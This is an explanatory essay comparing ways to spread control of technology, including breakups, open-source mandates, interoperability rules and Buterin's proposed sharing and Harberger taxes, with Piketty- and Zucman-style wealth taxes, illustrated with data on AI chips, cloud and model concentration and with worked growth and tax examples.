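# Spreading Control of Technology: Antitrust, Open-Source Mandates and Interoperability Rules Compared with a Global Wealth Tax

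## Wealth, control and the tools for spreading them

A powerful technology often starts out in few hands. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil in the late nineteenth century, AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network for much of the twentieth, and a small number of companies now build the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments that want to change this can spread the technology itself, by splitting up the company that holds it or by making that company share its inventions, publish its code or let rivals connect to its products. Or they can leave the technology where it is and spread the money it earns by taxing its owners.

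The growth of AI has revived the debate over whether spreading control of technology works better than taxing wealth. In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that spreading technology is better than the global wealth tax proposed by the French economist Thomas Piketty. In the same week the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, once machines can do all work, a global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. They are partly addressing different problems, since Buterin is mainly concerned with control, and Trammell and Patel with wealth.

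### Owning a share and having the say

Wealth is the value of what a person owns, minus debts. Control over a technology is the power to decide how people build, change, price and use it. The two usually go together because a company's owner normally runs it or chooses who does. But they can be separated, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a clear example.

Meta has a dual-class share structure, in which the Class A shares that the public buys carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a filing sent out before its annual meeting, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg held about 342 million of the company's 2.54 billion shares in April 2026, which gave him roughly 13.5% of the company and 60.8% of the votes. Other shareholders therefore get more than $86 of every $100 increase in Meta's value, but they cannot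 replace the board without Zuckerberg's support.

In May 2026 a proposal on Meta's dual-class share structure lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Meta AGM Results*, by a blogger who writes as corpgov, subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the 3.65 billion against and finds that 85.2% of the remaining votes backed the proposal. This assumes that Zuckerberg voted no, which is a safe guess because he has about 3.42 billion votes, far more than the total in favor.

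Many companies build products on an AI model that they can reach only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on its developer's computers. The API customer may be rich, and may make a great deal of money from the product, but cannot inspect the model, alter it or keep an old version running. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) contrasts this with model hubs, websites from which a developer can often download a model and modify a local copy. When OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

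Wealth and control of technology are closely related. The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025), in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, describes oligarchy as extreme wealth that its holders use to win and protect lasting personal advantage, and argues that a small group of very rich men has steered the largest technology platforms in line with their own beliefs. On that view, wealth gives its owners control, which they then use to protect their wealth. A tax that shrank the largest fortunes might therefore also weaken their owners' hold on technology, and a breakup that ended a monopoly's profits would also reduce its owners' wealth.

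### How each tool works

A *breakup*, or divestiture, is a binding order to split a company or sell part of it, usually issued after a competition authority wins a lawsuit or negotiates a settlement. Offices, staff, patents and customer contracts pass to a new company or a buyer, along with the right to run them. Rivals and customers gain if the pieces then compete with each other, but much less if each piece keeps its own monopoly. Shareholders need not lose anything, because they normally receive shares in the new companies or benefit from the sale price. A breakup can therefore shift control substantially while barely changing the distribution of wealth.

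A *conduct remedy*, also called a behavioural remedy, keeps the company whole but requires it to act differently. A court might forbid it to pay phone makers for exclusive placement, or to rank its own products above competitors' products. No property changes hands, but the company loses a choice it used to have, and the rivals shut out by that choice gain a chance to compete. Conduct remedies are hard to supervise because the company keeps its old incentives and somebody has to check for years that it complies. Many are part of a *consent decree*, a settlement of a government lawsuit that a court approves and can enforce, though a consent decree can also contain a breakup.

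Under *compulsory licensing*, a court or government orders a patent owner to let others use an invention, either free or at a set price. The owner keeps the patent and collects any royalties. The gain goes to firms that already have the skill and equipment to use the invention, because a patent does not teach everything a factory needs to know to produce it well. *Diffusion*, the spread of know-how and of the ability to modify a technology from its leaders to others, takes more than legal permission, so a licensing order that comes without engineers, manuals or training may achieve little of it.

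An *open-source mandate* goes further and obliges a developer to publish its code, or in the case of AI its model, so that others may use and modify it. Others receive copies, and the developer keeps the original. AI developers who publish voluntarily usually release *open weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, often without the training data or the code that produced them. A mandate could require only the weights, or the data and code as well. Anyone with enough computing power to run the model gains, including small companies, researchers, competitors, foreign governments and criminals. The developer can no longer charge for exclusive access, and neither it nor the government can recall the copies.

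An *interoperability rule* requires a company to let rival products work with its own. A messaging service might have to accept messages from other apps, or a phone maker might have to let another firm's headphones connect as quickly as its own. The company gives rivals access to a technical interface, and sometimes to data that its users want to move elsewhere. Rivals can then reach its customers, and customers can leave without losing their contacts or files. The company still decides how its own product works, so the rule spreads less control than publishing the code would. Outsiders can sometimes connect to a product without a rule or its maker's permission, as makers of cheap replacement ink cartridges do with printers. A government can help this *adversarial interoperability* by removing the legal threats against it.

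A *wealth tax* is levied on the value of everything a person owns, minus debts, whether or not those assets produce income. A yearly tax of 2% on a fortune of $1 billion would come to $20 million, even if the fortune consisted of shares that paid no dividend and that the owner never sold. An income tax, by contrast, generally applies only when a person receives a salary or dividend or sells an asset. A wealth tax moves money from the owner to the treasury and to whoever benefits from its spending, but it gives the company that the owner controls no new duty towards rivals or customers. If the owner has to sell assets to pay the tax, some control may pass to others, depending on whether those assets include voting shares and who buys them.

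Antitrust lawyers call only breakups "structural", because only a breakup alters the structure of the company. Narechania and Sitaraman accordingly list structural separations apart from interoperability and open-access rules. Campaigners use the word more loosely. Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* recommends structural remedies "such as divestitures" and mentions interoperability between AI models in the same phrase. Comparing the spread of technology with a wealth tax requires the wider sense, in which a *structural measure* is any rule that changes who can build on or modify a technology. This includes breakups, forced licensing, open-source mandates and interoperability rules. A court order to license patents is therefore a conduct remedy to antitrust lawyers but a structural measure in the wider sense, while a ban on exclusive contracts is a conduct remedy in both.

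### Who controls AI in 2026

Narechania and Sitaraman describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications. Control is concentrated in every layer except perhaps applications, where new products appear all the time but depend on the layers beneath.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates that give Nvidia around 80% of the world market for high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power lower, at about three-fifths. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon also make chips for their own data centres, which add to the world's computing power but are not counted in the same way as market sales. Nvidia's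 hold rests partly on CUDA, its toolkit of ready-made software. A firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia's hardware, which makes switching difficult even when a rival chip is cheaper or faster.

There are signs that this position is weakening. In China, where the US government has banned sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the company's share of the data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). A JPMorgan analyst estimates that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025 but accounts for only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy (Eastmoney, *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%*, 2026). These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first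 covers revenue from all customers and the second covers future orders from a few.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Together they took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Their shares for an earlier quarter in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* add up to 63%, so a rounded figure of about two-thirds is more sensible than an exact one.

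The research group Epoch AI has estimated who owns the computing power used for AI by converting each type of chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

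OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computers on which they train and run their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company can therefore be among the most advanced in AI and still depend on other companies for computing power, including some of its competitors.

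At the model layer, the most important distinction is between closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service or a cloud company's, and open-weight ones. Closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research at MIT and Georgia Tech that Brookings cites. The gap in ability is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the group's index of general capability. Epoch AI compares this to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

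The best open-weight models are Chinese. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in Epoch AI's October 2026 ranking of cyber capabilities and was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They do not think the same was true of DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so on that measure open models have kept pace with the frontier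 but not gained on it.

Distribution, or getting AI to users, is harder to express as a market share. The large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models alongside their own. Google puts AI answers into its search engine. Meta reported that an average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in December 2025, and it can add AI features to those apps without requiring a new download. A developer with a good model but no such audience must either attract its own users or make a deal with a company that already has them.

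## The case for spreading the technology

### Why small leads grow

Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of power*, published on 30 December 2025, starts from a fear of big government, big business and the big mob. All three drive progress, but each becomes dangerous once the others can no longer resist it. Buterin asks how a society can keep growing fast without one of them coming to dominate it. Most of his answer concerns economies of scale, which let a larger actor gain more per unit of resources than a smaller one.

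A company with twice the resources of its rival can usually make more than twice the progress, because it pays once to design a chip or train a model and then spreads the cost over more customers. Its lead therefore grows to a little over two to one the next year, and a little more the year after. If nothing interferes, the largest actor ends up far ahead of the rest.

Historically, something has usually interfered. Large organisations suffer from diseconomies of scale as departments fight each other and decisions get stuck between layers of management. Their know-how also leaks out as engineers change jobs, competitors take products apart to see how they work, and poorer countries import machines and learn to build their own.

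Buterin thinks both brakes are failing. Automation lets a small staff run a worldwide service, so a giant company no longer has to manage a giant workforce. Products are also harder to learn from. A factory owner who bought a steam engine could open it up, copy it and adapt it, but billions of people now use search engines and locked phones that only the makers can inspect and alter. He concludes that governments should mandate diffusion, since it no longer happens by itself.

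The evidence from AI supports Buterin's argument only in part. People can use chatbots and paid APIs without controlling the technology. But the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones, and no law required companies to publish them. The argument still holds if those releases can't be relied on to continue, which may well be the case, since they come from a handful of mostly Chinese companies that could stop.

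### The effect of diffusion in numbers

A made-up example shows how much a little diffusion can matter. If A is twice the size of B and grows 11% a year while B grows 10%, the ratio of A to B rises by about 0.9% a year and passes 3 after 45 years. Now suppose that each year, after both have grown, B also closes 2% of the remaining gap by learning from A. In the first year A grows from 2 to 2.22 and B from 1 to 1.10. B then gains 2% of the 1.12 gap, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.98.

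| Year | A's size relative to B, no diffusion | A's size relative to B, B closes 2% of the gap a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 1.82 |
| 25 | 2.51 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4.94 | 1.46 |

If r is this year's ratio, next year's is 1.11r ÷ (1.078 + 0.0222r). The ratio stops changing at r ≈ 1.44, where the denominator equals 1.11, so A stays ahead for ever but its relative lead no longer grows.

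This is an illustration, not a forecast, and its assumptions are generous to Buterin. It assumes that B has the skill and equipment to use what it learns, and that A keeps growing at 11% however much it has to share. It also keeps the growth rates fixed, whereas Buterin's argument implies that A's advantage would widen as A pulled away. Diffusion also has to keep pace with the leader. If A grew 15% a year, B's 2% would not stop the ratio from rising towards 3.1.

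### What Buterin would mandate

Governments have already tried some of his examples. The European Union requires phones to have a common USB-C charging port, which makes it harder for a company to build a closed range of accessories. China has pressed foreign companies to share technology with local partners in return for access to its market. The United States tried to ban non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival and taking their skills with them. Earlier in 2025, Buterin had also come to favour copyleft software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to publish the modified code.

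He also proposes two new taxes. One would fall on products, domestic or foreign, according to how proprietary they are, and would drop to zero if the maker shared the technology, for example by making it open source. He models it on the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a company selling $1 billion of proprietary devices a year would owe $100 million, while a company that published everything others needed to build on its devices would owe nothing.

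Somebody would have to decide what counts as sharing, and companies would have an incentive to share as little as they could. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that openness in AI is a spectrum, and that some supposedly open resources carry licence terms that stop people from using them to challenge their owner, citing the licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

The other proposal is a Harberger tax on intellectual property, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. The owner of a patent or copyright declares what it is worth and pays a yearly tax on that figure. In the usual version, the owner must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price. At a 5% rate, an owner who declares a patent to be worth $10 million pays $500,000 a year. Declaring only $2 million would save $400,000 a year, but then any rival could buy the patent at that price. The tax therefore makes it expensive to leave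 an invention unused merely to block others. It spreads control less reliably than publication does, because the buyer might be a larger company.

Buterin also wants to protect adversarial interoperability. His examples include alternative apps for reading and posting on social networks, and browser tools that remove advertising. With these, users could stay on a network their friends use while avoiding the parts that make money for its owner.

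### Why he prefers this to a wealth tax

Piketty's best-known argument is that fortunes tend to grow faster than the economy, so a global wealth tax is needed to restrain them. Buterin gives three reasons for preferring to spread technology, and the most basic is that it addresses the cause of these fortunes. A company grows without limit because nobody else can use or change what it has built. A wealth tax takes a share of the resulting fortune every year, but others still can't use or change the technology.

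He also thinks that spreading technology could make the world more productive, if governments do it well. A formula or a program does not wear out when more people use it. In the example above, A and B together reach a size of about 487 after 50 years without diffusion and 609 with it. The gain depends heavily on how well governments do it, because a company that must share every improvement gains less from making one. If the duty to share cut both growth rates by one percentage point, the combined size would reach only 387. B would still be larger than without diffusion, at 152 against 117, so a sharing rule can help the follower while making the world poorer.

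Buterin's remaining reason is that a wealth tax restrains billionaires but not authoritarian governments, which could even gain from it. He would offer every powerful actor, including states, the same choice: share key technology at a reasonable pace and grow with everyone else, or grow alone and lose access to the others. No group of countries has yet shown that it could hold a large state to such a bargain. Spreading dangerous technology also creates a safety problem, which he would address by speeding up defensive technology at the same time.

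### The freedom to leave, with or without permission

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, arrives at similar policies without a theory of growth. Doctorow (2021) writes in *Tech Monopolies and the Insufficient Necessity of Interoperability*, "I care about monopolies for exactly ..." He has little interest in more product choice for its own sake, and wants people, rather than executives, to have the final say over how they live.

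Doctorow thinks digital monopolies depend more on switching costs, meaning whatever a person must give up to leave a service, than on network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join. Economists usually emphasize network effects. People join Facebook because their friends are there, and they stay because leaving would mean losing contact with them. By contrast, a customer who changes phone company keeps the same number and can still call everyone. If Facebook had to exchange messages with rival services, its huge membership would become a reason to join any of them. Doctorow suggests requiring this interoperability in antitrust settlements and having governments buy only from companies that allow it.

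He does not trust such rules to work alone, because companies can sabotage them faster than regulators can respond. In 2012 Massachusetts voters required carmakers to give independent mechanics the diagnostic data that travelled over a car's internal wiring. Before the law took effect, carmakers began redesigning their cars to send the data wirelessly, which the law did not cover. Voters did not close the gap until 2020, and by then many mechanics had sold their businesses and gone to work for the carmakers' authorised centres.

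Doctorow wants outsiders to have the legal right to connect without permission, as a punishment for companies that cheat. He argues that a few students could have sold a $20 gadget that picked up the wireless signals if doing so had been lawful and safe. If Facebook degraded the interface it had promised to rivals, the rivals could switch to bots that read and post on their users' behalf. Any attempt by Facebook to block the bots would also block some real users.

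The main obstacle is the law. Article 6 of the EU's Copyright Directive requires member states to forbid people from breaking digital locks, even when doing so infringes nobody's copyright. In a talk quoted by Jatan (2026), in *The Post-American Internet?*, Doctorow argues that if the EU repealed the article, a European company that learned to unlock iPhones reliably would find customers worldwide. On his blog, Pluralistic (2026), he urges other countries to replace American software in government offices, telecoms and farm machinery with open systems that anyone can check. He admits that nobody has yet settled how best to do this.

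Doctorow and Buterin both support letting outsiders connect to a platform without its owner's permission, but their proposals differ in what the owner keeps. Under Doctorow's rule, Facebook would keep its code, but its users could leave and still reach their friends. Buterin's sharing tax would also push the company to open its code to others.

### Private power and democracy

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who worked on competition policy in the Biden White House, is more worried about what monopolies do to politics. In an early 2025 interview on the podcast Keen On America, he argued that free markets tend towards monopoly, and that monopolists then take as much wealth as they can from the rest of the economy, which angers those who lose out. If democratic governments do nothing, he said, a strongman such as Venezuela's Hugo Chávez uses that anger to win power. In his view, monopolists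 make matters worse because the best way to protect a monopoly is to control the government.

Wu calls this taking "extraction", which he defines in Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* as the power to get more money and value from people than they would give up in a competitive market. He told Fortune (2025) that an economy built on gaining market power and then extracting will, almost by definition, redistribute wealth upwards. This implies that spreading control would also spread wealth.

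Wu instead wants an economy with many centres of power. His favourite evidence is land reform. Denmark spread ownership of farmland in the early nineteenth century, and Taiwan and South Korea did so after the Second World War. All three later built large and prosperous middle classes, which Wu credits more to the early spread of productive assets than to high taxes. The comparison is suggestive, but the three countries differed in much else, and the code of an AI model may not be useful to a family in the way a plot of land is. His claim that a technology's effects depend on who owns what when it arrives is better supported. The cotton gin could have eased work on many small farms, but in the American South it strengthened plantation slavery.

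Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, turned similar worries into a legal programme. Her *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) argues that courts had come to judge monopolies mainly by consumer prices and so could not see the danger of Amazon, which kept prices low while it became infrastructure that its competitors depended on. Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) proposes banning companies from running a dominant platform while also competing with the businesses that rely on it. Congress had already applied this idea to railways in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred them, with one exception, from carrying goods in which they had a stake.

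Wu's remedies in *The Age of Extraction* (2025) include similar limits on lines of business, as well as breakups and utility-style regulation. *Is Antitrust Enough?* (Eby, 2026), a review in *The Nation*, objects that this "shuffles market share but not market logic". When eBay and PayPal separated in 2015, both kept the data on past transactions, so two companies could now mine the same purchases. Other giants or investment funds are also likely to buy any divested business. Eby would go further, putting digital infrastructure under public ownership and ending intellectual property as it now stands.

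The objection is strongest where the business itself is the problem. Two companies that make their money by tracking people may be no better for those people than one. But the objection does not apply in the same way to Wu's political worry, because a government will find it harder to serve two rivals that want different things than to serve a single company.

### Treating AI as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman apply this tradition to AI. They doubt that ordinary antitrust cases are enough, because courts act only after the harm is done, and they would rather write the rules in advance, as legislators did for railways, telephones and electricity. Their first target is cloud computing. A company that rents out computers and also sells AI models has a reason to favour its own models, so they would separate the two businesses and make the cloud a neutral supplier, much like an electricity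 company. Separation is easy to police because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

Separated companies could still turn customers away or charge some of them ruinous prices, so cloud providers and chip suppliers might have to serve every customer on equal terms and publish their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a common API, so that a developer could easily move an application from OpenAI's model to Google's. Another rule would have competing companies train a shared model together while each kept its own data, a technique called federated learning.

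They would also have government compete with private firms. A publicly run cloud could offer researchers and small firms an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google if it owned its computers rather than buying time on theirs. Cooperatives are another option. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures limited the voting rights of large shareholders in turnpikes, canals and banks, which gave more say to the local people who used them. Meta, by contrast, has a class of shares with ten votes each, which concentrates control among the people who hold them.

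They disagree sharply with Buterin on open source. Publishing a model does not reduce the concentration in chips and cloud computing, so people who want to run it still depend on the same few companies. Those companies can also take what others publish. In 2019 Amazon launched its own database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product. Openness can also strengthen the company that practises it. Google gave away Android, gained a vast number of apps, and now shares the phone market with Apple alone.

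Their 2024 warning that open models "may quickly fall behind" looks weak now, because such models have since followed the frontier closely. The point about chips has held up better, because ownership of AI computing power has since become more concentrated. Khan has been friendlier to open models. As chair of the commission, she argued in July 2024 that they could free start-ups from dependence on closed developers.

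### Changing what gets built

These proposals concern who controls a technology, while the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson focus on what it is used for. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that a new machine raises wages when it creates new tasks for workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. If it only replaces workers, output may rise while wages stagnate, as happened for decades in Britain early in the Industrial Revolution. The people who choose the direction of technology therefore hold enormous power, and Acemoglu and Johnson think a small group of technology leaders now makes that choice for everybody, with a strong bias towards automation.

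They want to influence that choice through government support for technology that makes workers more useful, an end to tax rules that favour machines over employees, stronger unions and a tax on digital advertising. They would also break up the largest technology companies, but only as a supplement, because several smaller companies might all pursue the same automation.

This is a problem for Buterin's argument. If a program replaces office workers, publishing its code lets every employer replace them, and probably sooner. Spreading the technology would then narrow the gap between companies but widen the gap between owners and workers. He could reply that thousands of people able to modify the program would find uses its original maker ignored, some of them helpful to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson would agree that a wider range of people should shape technology, but they would want its direction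 chosen deliberately.

### Redistribution first, later or as well?

The allies disagree most clearly over wealth taxes. Wu thinks relying on them is a mistake. He told Keen On America that letting people "pile up money and we'll tax it later" will not work, and neither will hoping that the winners will pay for everyone else. Acemoglu and Johnson see wealth taxes as a useful addition that can raise money and trim the largest fortunes, but that does not change what companies build.

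Doctorow wants wealth taxes urgently. His post *The case for a Canadian wealth tax* (Pluralistic, 2025) argues that high taxes on income and inheritance once kept fortunes in check, and that the rich then used their growing wealth to dismantle those taxes. He thinks income taxes now come too late because the fortunes already exist and their owners spend them on politics. In another Pluralistic post he sides with Piketty against billionaires who insist that nobody can tax the ultra-rich. His position directly challenges Buterin's claim that spreading technology acts on the cause, because if billionaires can buy enough influence to stop an interoperability law, their wealth is one of the causes.

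Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, takes the opposite view. In early January 2026 he objected to Trammell and Patel's proposal to tax capital. *Dos Capital*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes his reply as the claim that open markets are far better than redistribution. That paraphrase is hostile, and Tan's own essay, *The New Octopus*, is a better guide to what he would do. It compares today's platforms to the Southern Pacific Railroad, which dominated California around 1900 because farmers had no other way to ship their crops. Reformers regulated the railroad's rates but did not break it up.

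Tan worries mainly about companies that never get started. In December 2023, Apple cut off Beeper Mini, an app that let other phones join iMessage conversations. Investors also avoid a "kill zone" around the largest platforms, where they expect any newcomer to fail. Tan would weaken the barriers that protect incumbents from competitors by requiring platforms to open their APIs, stop favouring their own products and give rivals access to core resources such as Google's search index. He would also abolish non-compete clauses and protect open-source development from regulation. He told the Economic Club that he would rather see thousands of companies than seven worth a trillion dollars each.

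Much of this resembles what Doctorow and Buterin argue. But Tan would separate a company's businesses only if it defied the access rules for years, while Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to start with separation because access rules are so hard to enforce. The case of the Massachusetts carmakers supports their view. Tan's firm makes its money from start-ups and would gain from rules that helped them challenge Google and Apple. That does not make him wrong about the kill zone, but it may explain why his programme offers so little to people who will never found a company.

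Mowshowitz focuses on this gap. He argues that if AI and robots can do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, prices will fall and quality will rise, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway." Competition among thousands of companies would not help someone with nothing to sell. Buterin's plan has the same problem, but less severely, because free designs and software have some value even to a person without a job. To turn them into food or income, that person would still need robots, land and computing power, which somebody else would own.

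## The case for a global wealth tax

Piketty's case for a wealth tax starts from the observation that rich people save more of their income than others do and often earn higher returns, so their fortunes can pull further ahead every year. This could continue even if every company faced strong rivals, although many supporters of spreading technology hope that more open competition would also spread wealth.

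### Why fortunes outgrow the economy

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty compares the return on capital, *r*, with the growth rate of the economy, *g*. The return on capital is what owners gain each year from profits, interest, rent and rising prices, as a percentage of what they own. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 1%, the fortune of an owner who reinvests everything grows by 5% a year, while total output grows by 1%.

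The gap between the return on capital (*r*) and the economy's growth rate (*g*) does not create inequality by itself. Piketty (2016) points out in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* that when *r* is five times *g*, a family needs to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income for its wealth to grow as fast as the economy. If every family started with the same wealth and did this, they would stay equal. But families differ in how many heirs they have, how well they invest and how much they save. A large gap makes the resulting differences in wealth last longer and build up, because a little saving is enough to keep a big fortune growing.

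In his simulations, widening the gap from two percentage points to three raises the share of wealth that the richest 1% own from 20–30%, as in Europe or the United States today, to 50–60%, as in Europe before the First World War. The model is very simple, since families in it differ only in how much they like to save, but it suggests that a modest change in taxes or growth could have a large effect in the long run.

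In Piketty's models, inequality eventually levels off, though possibly at a very high level, because bad luck and divided inheritances keep breaking up fortunes. In *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics* (Piketty, 2015), he calls the common reading of his work, that inequality must rise forever, a simplification. Inequality does keep rising, however, if the richest people keep earning higher after-tax returns than everyone else. The economist Gabriel Zucman thinks this has been happening since the 1980s, and in *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard* (Zucman, 2024) he calls the resulting growth in concentration explosive.

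### Thirty years of compounding

Suppose a fortune grows by 7% a year while average wealth grows by 3% and the population stays the same. The fortune's share of all wealth then rises by a factor of 1.07 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.039, every year. After 30 years the share is about 3.1 times as large. A group that began with 4% of the world's wealth would have about 12.5%.

A yearly tax of 2% on the fortune lowers the factor to 1.07 × 0.98 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.018, so the share grows to 1.7 times its original size. A tax of about 3.7% would stop the share from growing, because 1.07 × 0.963 is about 1.03.

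| Year | Share of all wealth compared with year 0, no tax | With a 2% tax | With a 3.7% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Piketty uses the same reasoning to set tax rates. If the largest fortunes grow by 6–7% a year and average wealth by 1–2%, he thinks a government may need a top rate of 5% or more to keep wealth from becoming more concentrated. If all fortunes grew at the same speed, a much lower rate would be enough.

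This calculation doesn't require a monopoly. A family that owned a small piece of every company in a perfectly competitive economy would still grow richer relative to everyone else if it saved most of its return while other people spent most of theirs. Large investors can also earn higher returns without shutting anybody out of a market. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that America's biggest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and that Piketty attributes this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

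The example's numbers are close to real ones. Zucman uses the Forbes lists of billionaires to estimate that the wealth of the richest one-millionth of households grew by 7.1% a year after inflation between 1987 and 2024, while average wealth grew by 3.2%. The wealth of this group rose from 3% of world GDP to more than 13%. He estimates that these households earn 7.5% a year before tax on their wealth, compared with 6–7% for capital in general, and assumes that they spend only about 0.1% of it a year.

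The difference in returns before tax is therefore only about one percentage point, and much of the rest of the gap in growth probably comes from saving. Suppose breakups and interoperability rules worked well enough to cut the growth of the fortune in the example by a full point, from 7% a year to 6%. After 30 years, its share would still be 2.4 times as large. This is a serious problem for Buterin's claim that spreading technology deals with the cause of great fortunes, because competition does not make people save equally or earn the same return.

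The Forbes figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the richest one in a million households change from year to year. Founders of successful companies join the list and people whose investments fail drop off it, so the 7.1% describes the top places on the list rather than a typical family's fortune. Some of the growth must also come from new companies that came to dominate their markets, though it is unclear how much. Breakups and interoperability rules are meant to prevent that dominance.

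### A floor of 2% and a tax of 20%

Zucman's blueprint, which Brazil commissioned while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2024, starts with a weakness in the income tax. A billionaire who controls a company can have it keep its profits instead of paying dividends, and can borrow against the shares to fund a comfortable life instead of selling them. In much of Europe, a billionaire can also collect dividends through a personal holding company without paying income tax on them. Zucman estimates that billionaires pay individual taxes worth about 0.3% of their wealth a year. When all taxes are counted, including the corporate tax on their companies, French billionaires pay 27% of their income, about half the rate other French people pay.

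Under Zucman's plan, everybody with more than $1 billion would pay at least 2% of their wealth in individual taxes each year. A person with $10 billion who now pays $30 million would owe another $170 million. Someone with the same fortune who already pays $200 million in income tax would owe nothing more. Zucman therefore sees the plan as a fix to the income tax rather than a wealth tax. A country could collect the money through a wealth tax, or it could assume that billionaires earn 6% on their wealth and tax that income at 33%.

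About 2,800 billionaire households owned $14.2 trillion in 2024, and raising their taxes from 0.3% to 2% of that wealth would bring in about $242 billion a year. If they avoided or evaded a fifth of the increase, it would raise $193 billion. Extending the 2% minimum to everyone with more than $100 million would add between $100 billion and $140 billion, though data on those fortunes are much poorer.

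In rich countries the tax would raise billionaires' total tax rate from about 22% of income to 39%, close to what most other people pay. It would do less to stop their share of wealth from growing. Because the tax only tops up what they already pay, it would take about 1.7% of their wealth, and the fortune in the 30-year example would still grow to 1.9 times its original share. Zucman is more hopeful, because the tax would cut billionaires' return after tax from 7.2% to 5.5%, about the same as the average person's. But even at equal returns, billionaires would save much more of what they earned.

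Piketty now wants much higher rates. In June 2026 he and his colleagues launched the *Global Justice Report*, and the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* describes a permanent world wealth tax. The tax would start at €1.1 million per adult and reach 1% of the whole fortune at €2.2 million, 5% at €11 million, 10% at €55 million and 20% at €550 million. A €1 billion fortune earning 7% a year would fall below €550 million in about four years.

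Few people could pay a 20% annual wealth tax out of income, so most would have to sell assets or hand over shares to a new World Sovereign Fund. By 2035 the fund would own about a tenth of the world's capital. It would pay every country an equal amount per person for climate investment, health and education. Piketty's team estimate that the wealth tax would raise 8–10% of world GDP a year until 2029, most of it from people with less than a billion. By 2100, the share of personal wealth held by the richest 0.001% would fall from 6.4% to 0.05%.

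A tax of about 3.7% would stop the fortune in the example from gaining ground, so a 20% tax is meant to eliminate very large fortunes. Piketty's team also suggests capping any individual shareholder's votes in a large company at 10% and giving workers' representatives up to half the votes on its board. At Meta, the cap would cut Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 60.8% to 10%, whatever he paid in tax.

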